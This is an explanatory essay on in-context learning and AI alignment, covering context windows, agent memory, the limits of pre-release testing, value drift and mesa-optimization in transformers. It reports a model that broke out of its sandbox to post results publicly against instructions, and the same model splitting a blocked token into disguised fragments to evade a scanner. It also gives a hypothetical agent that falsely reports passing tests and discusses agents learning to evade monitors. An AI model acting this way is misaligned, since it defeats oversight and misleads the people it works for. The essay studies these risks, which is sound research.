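# What in-context learning means for AI alignment

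## How a model with fixed weights learns from its context

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from information in the text it is processing, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a user can define a new word in a chat, and the model can then use it correctly. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because most of the evidence that a model behaves well comes from before its release, while in-context learning continues afterwards in every conversation.

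### From context to text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a sentence, the software around the model draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. This repeats until the model outputs a marker for the end of its answer.

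The context is the text that goes into the function. In a chat product, it includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents or tool results, and the model's earlier replies. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the context as a "working memory", separate from the text used in training. On each turn, the system feeds in the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the next turn's input. The model seems to remember earlier messages because it processes them again on each turn.

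The context has a maximum length, called the context window. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens. In early 2026, Anthropic's standard window was 200,000 tokens, and the company offered a million on some models in beta. Software can also remove text from the context. Some chat interfaces discard the oldest messages first, and Anthropic's software removes most of the reasoning that preceded the model's earlier replies.

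The numbers inside the function are the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets them, and in ordinary use nothing alters them.

### Teaching a word that does not exist

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave in-context learning its name. In one demonstration, the prompt defined an invented word, "whatpu", as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania, and gave a human-written example sentence about whatpus. GPT-3 then had to write sentences using other made-up words from their definitions. For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it produced a sentence that begins "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The phrasing is a little awkward because the definition of "screeg" already includes "at", but the model had put a verb defined in the prompt into the past tense. The researchers ran the examples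 in one sitting and did not retry or omit any.

Six hand-made examples are weak evidence, and a model might partly guess a word's meaning from its sound. *WinoDict* (2022), a later test built on the same idea, controls for this. It poses puzzles whose answers depend on the meaning of an invented word, and it compares results with and without the definition in the prompt. Without the definition, even the largest model tested, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, fell to chance, so the models were learning the word from its definition. Even with the definition, models scored at least 18 points lower on the invented words than on the original puzzles in ordinary English.

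A model can also learn from examples in its context instead of definitions. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with stray symbols in them and asked it to remove the symbols. Without any change to the weights, accuracy rose as they added worked examples to the prompt, and it rose more steeply in larger models. They called a prompt with no examples "zero-shot", one with a single example "one-shot" and one with more, typically 10 to 100, "few-shot".

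Contexts can now contain far more than a definition. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 long contexts full of material that models could hardly have seen in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country with its own precedents, and set tasks that depend on it. Without the context, the one model tested this way solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did learn from context, but quite unreliably, and they often failed because they ignored what it contained. These scores date from February 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

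For alignment, the useful definition of in-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour caused by information in its context, with the weights unchanged. That information can be a definition, a rule, a document, a series of examples, a complaint from the user, or an error message from a tool. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, only for prompts with a handful of examples, and Dou and colleagues use "context learning" for the harder kind of learning they measure.

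Researchers have long disagreed about whether "learning" is the right word. Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms were meant to be neutral on whether the model learns a task afresh during use or recognises one from training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, calling in-context learning an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining. It also lists several rival accounts, including Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

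### What training does, and what developers check

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text. At each point in the text, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any kind of text, including recipes and threats.

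A base model picks up in-context learning during pretraining, without anyone programming it in. Brown and colleagues point out that a single stretch of training text sometimes repeats the same small task, as a vocabulary list or a page of sums does. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines predicts the rest better, and pretraining rewards better prediction. They describe pretraining as an outer loop that changes the weights slowly, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within each stretch of text and leaves the weights unchanged.

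Developers turn the base model into a product by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Safety training is the part of this process meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Like pretraining, it changes the weights, so it affects how the model responds to contexts in general, but it cannot determine which contexts the model will be given.

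Developers go back and forth between this training and testing until the results satisfy them. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe the usual range of tests:

- benchmarks, which pose single questions and score the answers;
- scripted or simulated conversations of several turns;
- agent evaluations, in which the model acts over many steps with tools and sees the results of its own actions;
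- red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour on purpose.

Developers run these tests on the version they plan to release. They often also test variants, such as a copy without the training against harmful outputs, to find out what the model could do if that training failed. A model's pre-release assurance is all the evidence from training and testing that it will behave as intended.

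This assurance has weaknesses unrelated to learning after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. Partly for such reasons, developers also filter what goes into and comes out of a model, and monitor it in use. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering of safeguards "defence-in-depth".

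### What carries over from one use to the next

How much a system can change after release depends on what it keeps and for how long. On this basis, Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a frozen system from three levels of continual learning, which they label CL1 to CL3. They call a run of turns within one context window a session.

| Kind of system | What adapts | How long the change lasts | What happens to "screeg" |
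|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over between queries | The next query starts without it |
| In-context (CL1) | The context | Until the session ends | The system can use it for the rest of Monday's session |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store of text or data | Across sessions | The system can use it on Tuesday, if it saved a note and retrieves it |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | The system can use it on Tuesday with an empty context |

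In a "frozen" model, nothing passes from one query to the next. The model can still respond to a definition or a hundred worked examples within a single query, which is how GPT-3 was given the invented words. When a user pastes a long list of examples into a frozen system, the in-context learning lasts for one answer.

A system can also combine these levels. An ordinary chat product with a memory feature adapts within a session and stores notes for later ones. A developer can give each user a separate store or use one store for everyone. With a shared store, a note from one user's session can appear in another's. Pacchiardi and colleagues focus on changes that happen automatically as the system is used, so they leave out one-off changes to the weights that somebody has to decide to make, such as a customer's fine-tuning run or a new version from the developer.

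Other writers define learning differently. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts updates to the weights and to the persistent state of the software around the model. A lesson that is lost when the session ends would not seem to meet that definition. Leaving such lessons out would be odd in a report on alignment, since an agent can do a good deal of harm in one session. The discussion below covers adaptation within a session and adaptation kept in external memory, and mentions changes to the weights after release only for comparison.

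External memory extends in-context learning across sessions by saving text that can be loaded into the context later. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions, such as build commands that worked, patterns in the code, and mistakes to avoid. At the start of a new session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever is less, into the context. The notes then affect the model as any other text in the context does. They have no effect in a session where the file isn't read.

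Compaction lets a single session continue when it outgrows its context window. The software replaces the long context with a summary. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, gives the example of a research agent comparing eight animals and microbes used to study ageing. The eight review documents total about 329,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token window. By default, Anthropic's compaction starts once the context reaches 150,000 tokens, and it summarises everything, including the user's messages, the model's replies, tool results and earlier summaries.

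A compacted summary of the context loses detail by design. Over-aggressive compaction can drop something whose importance only becomes clear later, and a user's instruction from the first hour can be lost as easily as any other line. The summary also doesn't carry over to the next session automatically. If an agent has worked out that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate and the next session needs to start from that finding, the agent has to write it down in external memory.

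### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

People sometimes take "the weights do not change after release" to mean that the model does not change either. In one sense they are right. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $c$ for the context. The model computes

$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid c),$$

the probability of each possible next token given that context. With $\theta$ fixed, this function is fixed too, and the same context yields the same probabilities on the day of release and a year later. (The answers may still differ, because the software draws tokens at random from those probabilities. That is noise, and has nothing to do with learning.)

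The model's behaviour, though, is what the function returns for the contexts it receives. Adding a definition of "screeg" to $c$ shifts the probabilities towards sensible uses of the word, and removing it shifts them back. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in the prompt, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, using the same 175 billion weights each time. These differences are small, but on the invented words of *WinoDict*, the context raised scores from chance to above chance.

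A model's own output feeds this process as well. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the product

$$p_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

so every token the model produces becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. Over a session the loop widens. The user reacts to the answer, or a tool returns a result that the model's request called up, and the reaction goes into the context too. Pacchiardi and colleagues put this in terms of an internal state $z_{s,t}$, the condition of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$. The output to a query $x$ then comes from $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system $z$ never moves. In a system that learns in context, the weights inside $z$ hold still while the record of the conversation grows, and the same question can get a different answer at turn 200 from the one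 it got at turn 1. Two copies of one release, working for different people, can drift apart without anyone having touched either of them.

If a change in a model's behavior comes only from its context, the model will behave as it did when released once a new session starts with an empty context and no stored notes, whereas a change to the weights would persist.

People agree on all of this but disagree about how much it matters. They dispute whether assurances from before release still hold once a model has learned something in use, and whether in-context learning amounts to an optimization process inside the model or only selects behaviour that training had already put there. They also dispute whether lessons stored as text are easier to oversee than lessons stored in weights, whether long sessions weaken good behaviour in practice, and whether a better understanding of the mechanisms would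 let anyone predict it.

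## The view that assurances given before release do not cover later learning

Several researchers think that evidence gathered before release may not apply to the system people end up using, because the model goes on learning from its context. The core of their argument has four steps:

1. A model's behaviour depends on its context.
2. Tests before release sample some contexts.
3. Use produces contexts that the tests did not sample, partly because the model's own outputs help to create them.
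4. So a test result limits how often the model can misbehave only in contexts of the kind that testers sampled.

Hardly anyone disputes that a model's behaviour depends on context, or that testers can only sample the possible contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different contexts of just ten tokens.

In use, a model's answers feed back into its context and affect its later answers. This does not happen in a benchmark of separate questions, where the testers write everything in advance and the model's answer to question 7 has no effect on question 8. Suppose a coding agent guesses wrongly at turn 5 why a program fails, edits three files because of that guess, and reads the files again at turn 90. No tester wrote that context, and a different guess would have led to a different one.

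### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 contexts at random from some distribution, runs the model once on each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate on that distribution is $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

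The developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in less than about 0.1% of contexts from that distribution.

If every test was a conversation of at most 20 turns, but some real sessions run for hundreds, the developer has not tested the model at turn 300. The clean result is then compatible with any failure rate at that point.

Adding a few long sessions to the tests helps little. If one test in a thousand is a long session, the developer runs three of them, and three runs without a failure only lower the upper bound on the failure rate in long sessions to 63%. The bound for the whole test distribution is still 0.1%, because long sessions are so rare in it. If they make up 2% of real use, an overall failure rate above 1% would be consistent with the test results.

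The tests still provide some evidence about long sessions. A developer who sees a model refuse 3,000 versions of a harmful request will reasonably expect it to refuse the next version too. But that expectation depends on how well the model's training carries over to new contexts. People who trust pre-release tests are relying mostly on this carry-over, which the statistical bound cannot establish.

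Long sessions also give a model more chances to fail, even if it learns nothing. At a constant failure rate of 0.1% per answer, a session of 500 answers has a 39% chance of containing at least one failure. A failure late in a session therefore does not by itself show that the model's behaviour has changed.

Both effects may be present in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not caught. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in) and then posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in that situation, so the cause could be persistence rather than learning.

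In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. This is closer to in-context learning, because the block changed what the model did next. OpenAI concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." The company chose the examples and gave no failure rates, so its account shows a gap in the tests but not how large it was.

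### How a new belief can change what an agent does

Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of agents built on language models, made an early version of the argument about memory. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he uses "memory" to mean learning that lasts beyond one session, and compares a model without it to a person with severe amnesia who cannot learn anything new. Such a person could follow written instructions but would struggle in most office jobs, so companies have a strong reason to give agents memory.

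An agent with memory will store useful facts, such as which folder a report goes in. It may also store beliefs that affect how it applies its values. Herd gives the example of an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and saves that conclusion. Its values have not changed, but it now applies them very differently. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

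The agent would pass a test of whether it is honest with people, so the test would not detect the problem in advance. Keeping the agent from forming the belief would also be hard. Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate learning that shifts alignment from learning that makes an agent useful.

Herd acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He cited reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and of long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but he had not studied these reports closely or reproduced them. He also knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, though agents such as Claude Code have since begun to keep notes for themselves. In a later comment on Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), he said he had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, though still not very optimistic.

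### What developers lose after release

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the view. Herd is one of the seven authors, so the series extends his argument and is not independent support for it. They use "continual learning" to mean persistent updates to an agent during use, whether to its weights, context, memory, tools or surrounding software. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes what they think could go wrong.

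One concern is that developers lose control over generalization, meaning how lessons from one situation carry over to others. During training, a company can remove tasks that would teach bad habits. After release, the agent learns from whatever work its users give it, and some of that work rewards bad habits. The paper compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or salespeople who get better at manipulating customers. It also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. These cases make the concern plausible, but they don't show how often the problem would arise.

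Agents might also change their values by reflecting on them. In what Richard Ngo calls "value systematization", an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, some people start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care above all about maximising welfare.

An agent might start reflecting on its goals for practical reasons. On a long task, it helps to ask whether a step is worth doing, and the agent could extend that habit to larger goals. If being helpful conflicts with being harmless, the agent might settle the conflict by ranking one above the other. Developers sometimes encourage reflection too. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its core values and endorse them.

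A change in how an agent understands the world could have a similar effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare while being indifferent to other people's. An agent could revise its values after such a discovery, in ways its developers did not foresee. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about whether reflecting on goals would cause this kind of change. The question matters more for an agent with memory, which can keep its conclusions after a session ends and, if the memory is shared, pass them to other agents.

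The authors' other main concern is the loss of what they call the last-mover advantage. With a frozen model, safety measures come last: the developer finishes training and testing, and nothing changes the model afterwards. With continual learning, the agent keeps changing after those measures are in place. The post describes three consequences:

- **Tests become less informative.** Automated tools can put a new model through thousands of scenarios. But an agent in use may have months of memories, and testers would struggle to recreate the chain of events behind them, a point the authors take from Alex Mallen.
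- **Filtering training data protects less.** A developer can keep dangerous material out of pretraining, but an agent might learn it later. An attacker could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset.
- **Monitoring can train the agent to evade it.** Some developers may use a weaker, trusted model to check the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model sees the scores and learns from them, it could learn how to get past the monitor.

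Some safeguards still act after the agent has learned something. An output filter, for example, checks each answer regardless of what the agent has learned. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate these safeguards on the model they tested before release, so a filter or monitor could miss kinds of failure that appear later.

Stephanie Chan, a machine-learning researcher, takes a similar view. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), she argues that many existing methods assume a static model, take place before release, and cost too much to repeat continually. She applies this to model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and test results, and to training based on human feedback. Repeating the tests could also create a new problem, because a model that learns from being tested may adapt to the tests.

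Chan thinks the seriousness of this problem depends on how many models there are, how often they update, and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, with updates every minute. In the 2025 version of the talk, she also suggested that researchers might avoid the problem by solving continual learning in a way that keeps a model's core values stable while its other beliefs change. She borrowed the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described beliefs as a web in which experience mostly revises the edges.

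### Which claims depend on changing the weights

Some of these writers are mainly concerned with changes to a model's weights. Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), excludes memory features and document retrieval. He imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When CodeBot refuses a request, users sometimes object that they are security professionals, which is often true. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns to refuse less often, although nobody has attacked it, and the refusal tests run before release no longer describe its behaviour.

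Something similar could happen to an agent with fixed weights. It might save a note that one user tests systems for security flaws, and then refuse that user's requests less often. But the note leaves the safety training in the weights intact, and deleting the note would remove its effect. Updates to CodeBot's weights could overwrite the safety training.

The table shows the smallest change each claim requires.

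| Claim | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Tests limit the failure rate only in the kinds of context sampled | The context |
| A new belief or a bout of reflection changes how an agent applies its values | The context, for one session; external memory or weights, for longer |
| Testers cannot recreate months of an agent's experience | External memory or weights |
| An agent learns material that developers filtered out of its training | The context, for small amounts; probably external memory or weights, for large amounts |
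| Ordinary use overwrites safety training | The weights |
| Developers would have to keep repeating expensive alignment training | Mainly the weights |

In her slides, Chan lists in-context learning among today's examples of "weak continual learning", but notes that its lessons disappear after each use. The argument that pre-release assurances do not cover later learning still applies to in-context learning, because a model can encounter an untested context within a single session.

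### What learning adds to the problem of untested inputs

All software receives inputs that nobody has tested. No company tests its spreadsheet program on every possible spreadsheet, yet people rely on these programs every day. Incomplete testing is therefore no special reason to distrust language models, unless learning makes the problem worse.

Knoche replies that it is already hard to guarantee that a fixed function is safe for every input, and harder still if the function changes its own weights. The second point doesn't apply to in-context learning, where the function stays fixed and a session of 300 turns is, from a programmer's point of view, just a very long input.

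A better answer looks at how these inputs come about. An agent might tell a user that all the tests passed when it has not run them. The user thanks it, and the agent saves a note that users like short, confident reports. In the next session it reads the note, writes another confident report, and is thanked again. These changes accumulate because each session starts from what the agent kept from the last one. Feedback also steers them, because the agent does more of whatever people reward, including things they would not reward if they knew the facts. The changes are also specific to one deployment. A user who checked the test logs would have taught the same model something different, so the developer learns less about the other copies by testing one.

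Ordinary software has some of these features. A database can develop a fault after months of use, and two customers' databases will contain different records. The role of feedback is more distinctive, though recommendation systems have long adapted to what people click on. A general-purpose agent differs in the range of behaviour that feedback could affect, from how it writes a report to whether it follows a security rule.

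Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a related objection, that nobody can test agents thoroughly before release because users keep building new kinds of agent around the same model. They accept this difficulty and see it as a further reason to study how agents change over time.

The argument is much stronger for long-running agents than for short chats. In a short chat that starts with an empty context, a model has little time to learn anything new, and developers can test many similar chats. An agent that works for days, acts on the results of its own decisions, and reads its notes from earlier sessions could end up with a context very different from any that developers tested.

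### Why untested does not mean worse

None of this shows that learning after release will make a model behave worse. If the developer in the worked example has no tests at turn 300, the failure rate there could be 50% or 0.01%. A user's corrections might make an agent more careful than it was at release. Herd says reflection could be good or bad for alignment. Subramani and colleagues think some changes in values would be desirable, and that continual learning could let developers correct mistakes soon after they appear.

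The conclusion that models will get worse requires a further premise about the direction of change. A post on Redwood Research's blog states one such premise, the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis": an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if people select those modifications for alignment using fixed, unreliable measures. The post's author does not think this always holds. The hypothesis is most plausible when the measure rewards something other than good behaviour, as when a user approves a confident report without checking it. If users do check, their feedback could make the agent more honest.

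## The view that in-context learning is a form of learned optimization

According to the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, the pressure towards misalignment comes from outside the model, from the measures people use to select its modifications. Some researchers see a possible source inside the model. They think training has produced a learning algorithm within it that runs on whatever the context contains. Such an algorithm would work towards its own objective, which no developer chose.

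### Optimizers that training produces

The vocabulary for this view comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the right ones. A program that compares plans and picks the best also fits.

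A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. A person searched for a good design, and the cap is the result. Image classifiers, too, are generally the result of a search but do not search themselves. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the computation inside it, so good results alone cannot show whether it is one.

Training searches for good weights, and it could find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is what training selects for, and the mesa-objective is what the mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its outputs. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers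 want.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a simple reason to expect a mismatch between the base objective, which programmers write down, and the mesa-objective, which emerges from training. Training keeps whatever scores well on the training data, and several objectives may score equally well there. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the agent may head for the object.

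The agent in this example still navigates mazes as well as before, but it goes to the wrong place. Testers who had only mazes with red doors would see it succeed every time. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned. They compare this situation to human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who often care about other things, though they warn that the analogy would fail if examined closely.

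In 2019 this was mostly theory. Hubinger and colleagues thought that machine-learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and were unsure whether later ones would. In-context learning was an obvious place to look for learned optimization. Brown and colleagues soon called it the inner loop of pretraining, but left open what that loop computes.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

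von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, answered that question for a very simple case. Their result concerns one part of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A self-attention layer computes a query from each token's vector, and a key and a value from each vector that token can draw on. It compares the query with every key and adds the values to the token's vector, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. Standard layers first put the match scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them add up to one. A linear self-attention layer uses the raw scores instead.

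The task is linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line rule to examples. Suppose the context holds two examples, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, and the model must predict $y$ when $x=3$. The rule has the form $y=wx$, and $w=2$ fits both examples, so the correct answer is 6.

A programmer could find $w$ by gradient descent. The loss is half the mean squared error over the $N$ examples:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2.$$

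Each step moves $w$ downhill on this loss, by an amount that depends on a step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2, the errors on the two examples are $-2$ and $-4$, so

$$\Delta w=-0.1\,\big[(-2)(1)+(-4)(2)\big]=1.$$

The weight becomes 1, and the prediction at $x=3$ goes from 0 to 3. At the second step the errors are $-1$ and $-2$, the weight rises to 1.5, and the prediction becomes 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 6.

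Von Oswald and colleagues found weights for a linear self-attention layer that produce the same predictions, although the layer never stores the updated $w$ anywhere. Their construction works as follows:

1. Each example goes in as a single token that holds both numbers, $(x_i,y_i)$. The question goes in as $(3,0)$.
2. The keys and queries copy $x$ and ignore $y$. The match between the question and an example is then the product of their $x$-values, which gives $3\times1=3$ and $3\times2=6$.
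3. The value for each example is the error of the starting rule, $w_0x_i-y_i$. Since $w_0=0$, the values are $-2$ and $-4$.
4. A final matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/N$, here 0.1.

The layer therefore adds $0.1\,[3(-2)+6(-4)]=-3$ to the second number in the question's token. A later part of the network can reverse the sign to get 3, which is the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

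The layer applies the same operation to the examples themselves. This reduces their $y$-values from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which is what remains after subtracting the predictions of the rule $y=1x$. A second, identical layer then applies the operation to these remainders.

| | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$-value in the first example's token | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $y$-value in the second example's token | 4 | 2 | 1 |
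| Second number in the question's token | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Weight $w$ in ordinary gradient descent | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Prediction at $x=3$ | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

The learning shows up only in the vectors that the layer is processing.

### What trained networks learn

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. Each problem had a new random rule, so the layer could not succeed by memorising answers.

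The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. Both methods got worse in the same way when the inputs covered a wider range than in training. After correcting for scale, the researchers could also average the trained weights with the hand-built ones without losing accuracy. This is good evidence that the layer had learned the same algorithm, because averaging the weights of two unrelated methods would probably reduce accuracy even if their outputs were similar.

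Deeper linear networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. With softmax and other standard components restored, the networks still resembled gradient descent, but less closely. The researchers expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning and said that other mechanisms might produce it too.

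These networks had been trained specifically to do regression in context, whereas a base language model is trained only to predict the next token. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to language modeling, training transformers to predict the next item in sequences of vectors. Each sequence followed its own random rule for producing the next vector from the last, so a network could predict well only by working out the rule from the sequence so far.

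Single linear layers again learned an almost exact step of gradient descent. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) with 16, and the simplified network behaved nearly the same. This regularity suggests that the network learned a compact algorithm rather than many special cases.

They also studied full transformers with softmax and up to seven attention layers. The first layer learned to join each item to the one before it, which turns a sequence into a set of worked examples. Induction heads, which are circuits that continue repeated patterns, begin with the same step. As the sequence grew longer, the network's error fell much as it would under seven steps of the proposed algorithm.

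The evidence about what happens inside these full networks is less direct. The researchers fitted simple decoders to each layer's activity and could decode the next item more accurately from later layers, but almost any layered predictor would probably show this. They could also decode an intermediate quantity that their algorithm needs, which is stronger evidence because a network using some other method would be less likely to compute it.

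The trained networks could also learn to solve regression problems from examples in the context, although they had trained only on sequences. Their error rose briefly before it fell, as other researchers had seen in large language models. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the rise to the first layer, which joined each answer to the next, unrelated question as well as to its own. They called their system a toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs, and said that more work was needed to understand its role outside such controlled settings.

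### Fitting data and pursuing outcomes

Someone who calls a model a mesa-optimizer could be making any of three claims:

1. The model runs an optimization algorithm.
2. That algorithm has an objective.
3. The objective concerns outcomes in the world.

The regression results support the claims that a model can run an optimization algorithm and that the algorithm has an objective, because the trained layers carry out gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the examples in the context. The results do not support the claim about outcomes. The layer in the worked example calculates how badly a rule fits two pairs of numbers it has already received. It doesn't represent what happens after it outputs 3, or compare possible outputs by their effects.

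Most of the danger that alignment researchers worry about depends on whether the learned optimizer has a goal in the world. Such a system has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any such goal, while a system that only reduces its error on past data has no such reasons.

Alignment researchers debated this online when discussing the 2023 regression paper. One took it as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another objected that much of the usual discussion of mesa-optimizers does not apply to an optimizer that never evaluates real-world consequences. A third replied that the 2019 definition does not mention consequences, and that a definition limited to power-seeking agents would exclude gradient descent. They agreed, though, that the networks in the paper were not pursuing outcomes.

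One commenter doubted that the layer even has an objective in the required sense. The 2019 definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, but the layer contains only a fixed formula that happens to be the gradient of the squared error. The same layer could not be made to minimise a different loss, such as the absolute error. If a system counts as an optimizer only if it can be redirected to a new objective, this layer does not qualify.

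That requirement seems too strict here, since knowing that the layer reduces squared error is enough to predict what it will do with new examples. But the objection does show how far the layer is from a general planner. A network that could switch between three losses on instruction would come closer to meeting the definition, but nobody has established how much flexibility is enough.

In these experiments, training produced an internal optimizer. This weakens one argument against mesa-optimization, which holds that such an optimizer would be too inefficient or too unnatural for training to find. A sceptic can still argue that training favours optimizers that only fit data, since next-token prediction rewards only accurate predictions.

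### Context as a temporary change of weights

The constructions above apply to simplified layers and particular tasks. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about the transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. It showed that a context has the same effect on the block's output as a particular change to the feedforward network's weights.

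Let $x$ be the current token and $C$ the context before it. Write $A(x)$ for the output of the attention layer without the context, $A(C,x)$ for its output with the context, and $W$ for the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. As long as $A(x)$ is not zero,

$$W\,A(C,x)=(W+\Delta W)\,A(x),\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\,[A(C,x)-A(x)]\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}.$$

One can check this by multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$. The result is $W[A(C,x)-A(x)]$, which is exactly the difference that the context made. For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and suppose the context moves the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Then

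$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

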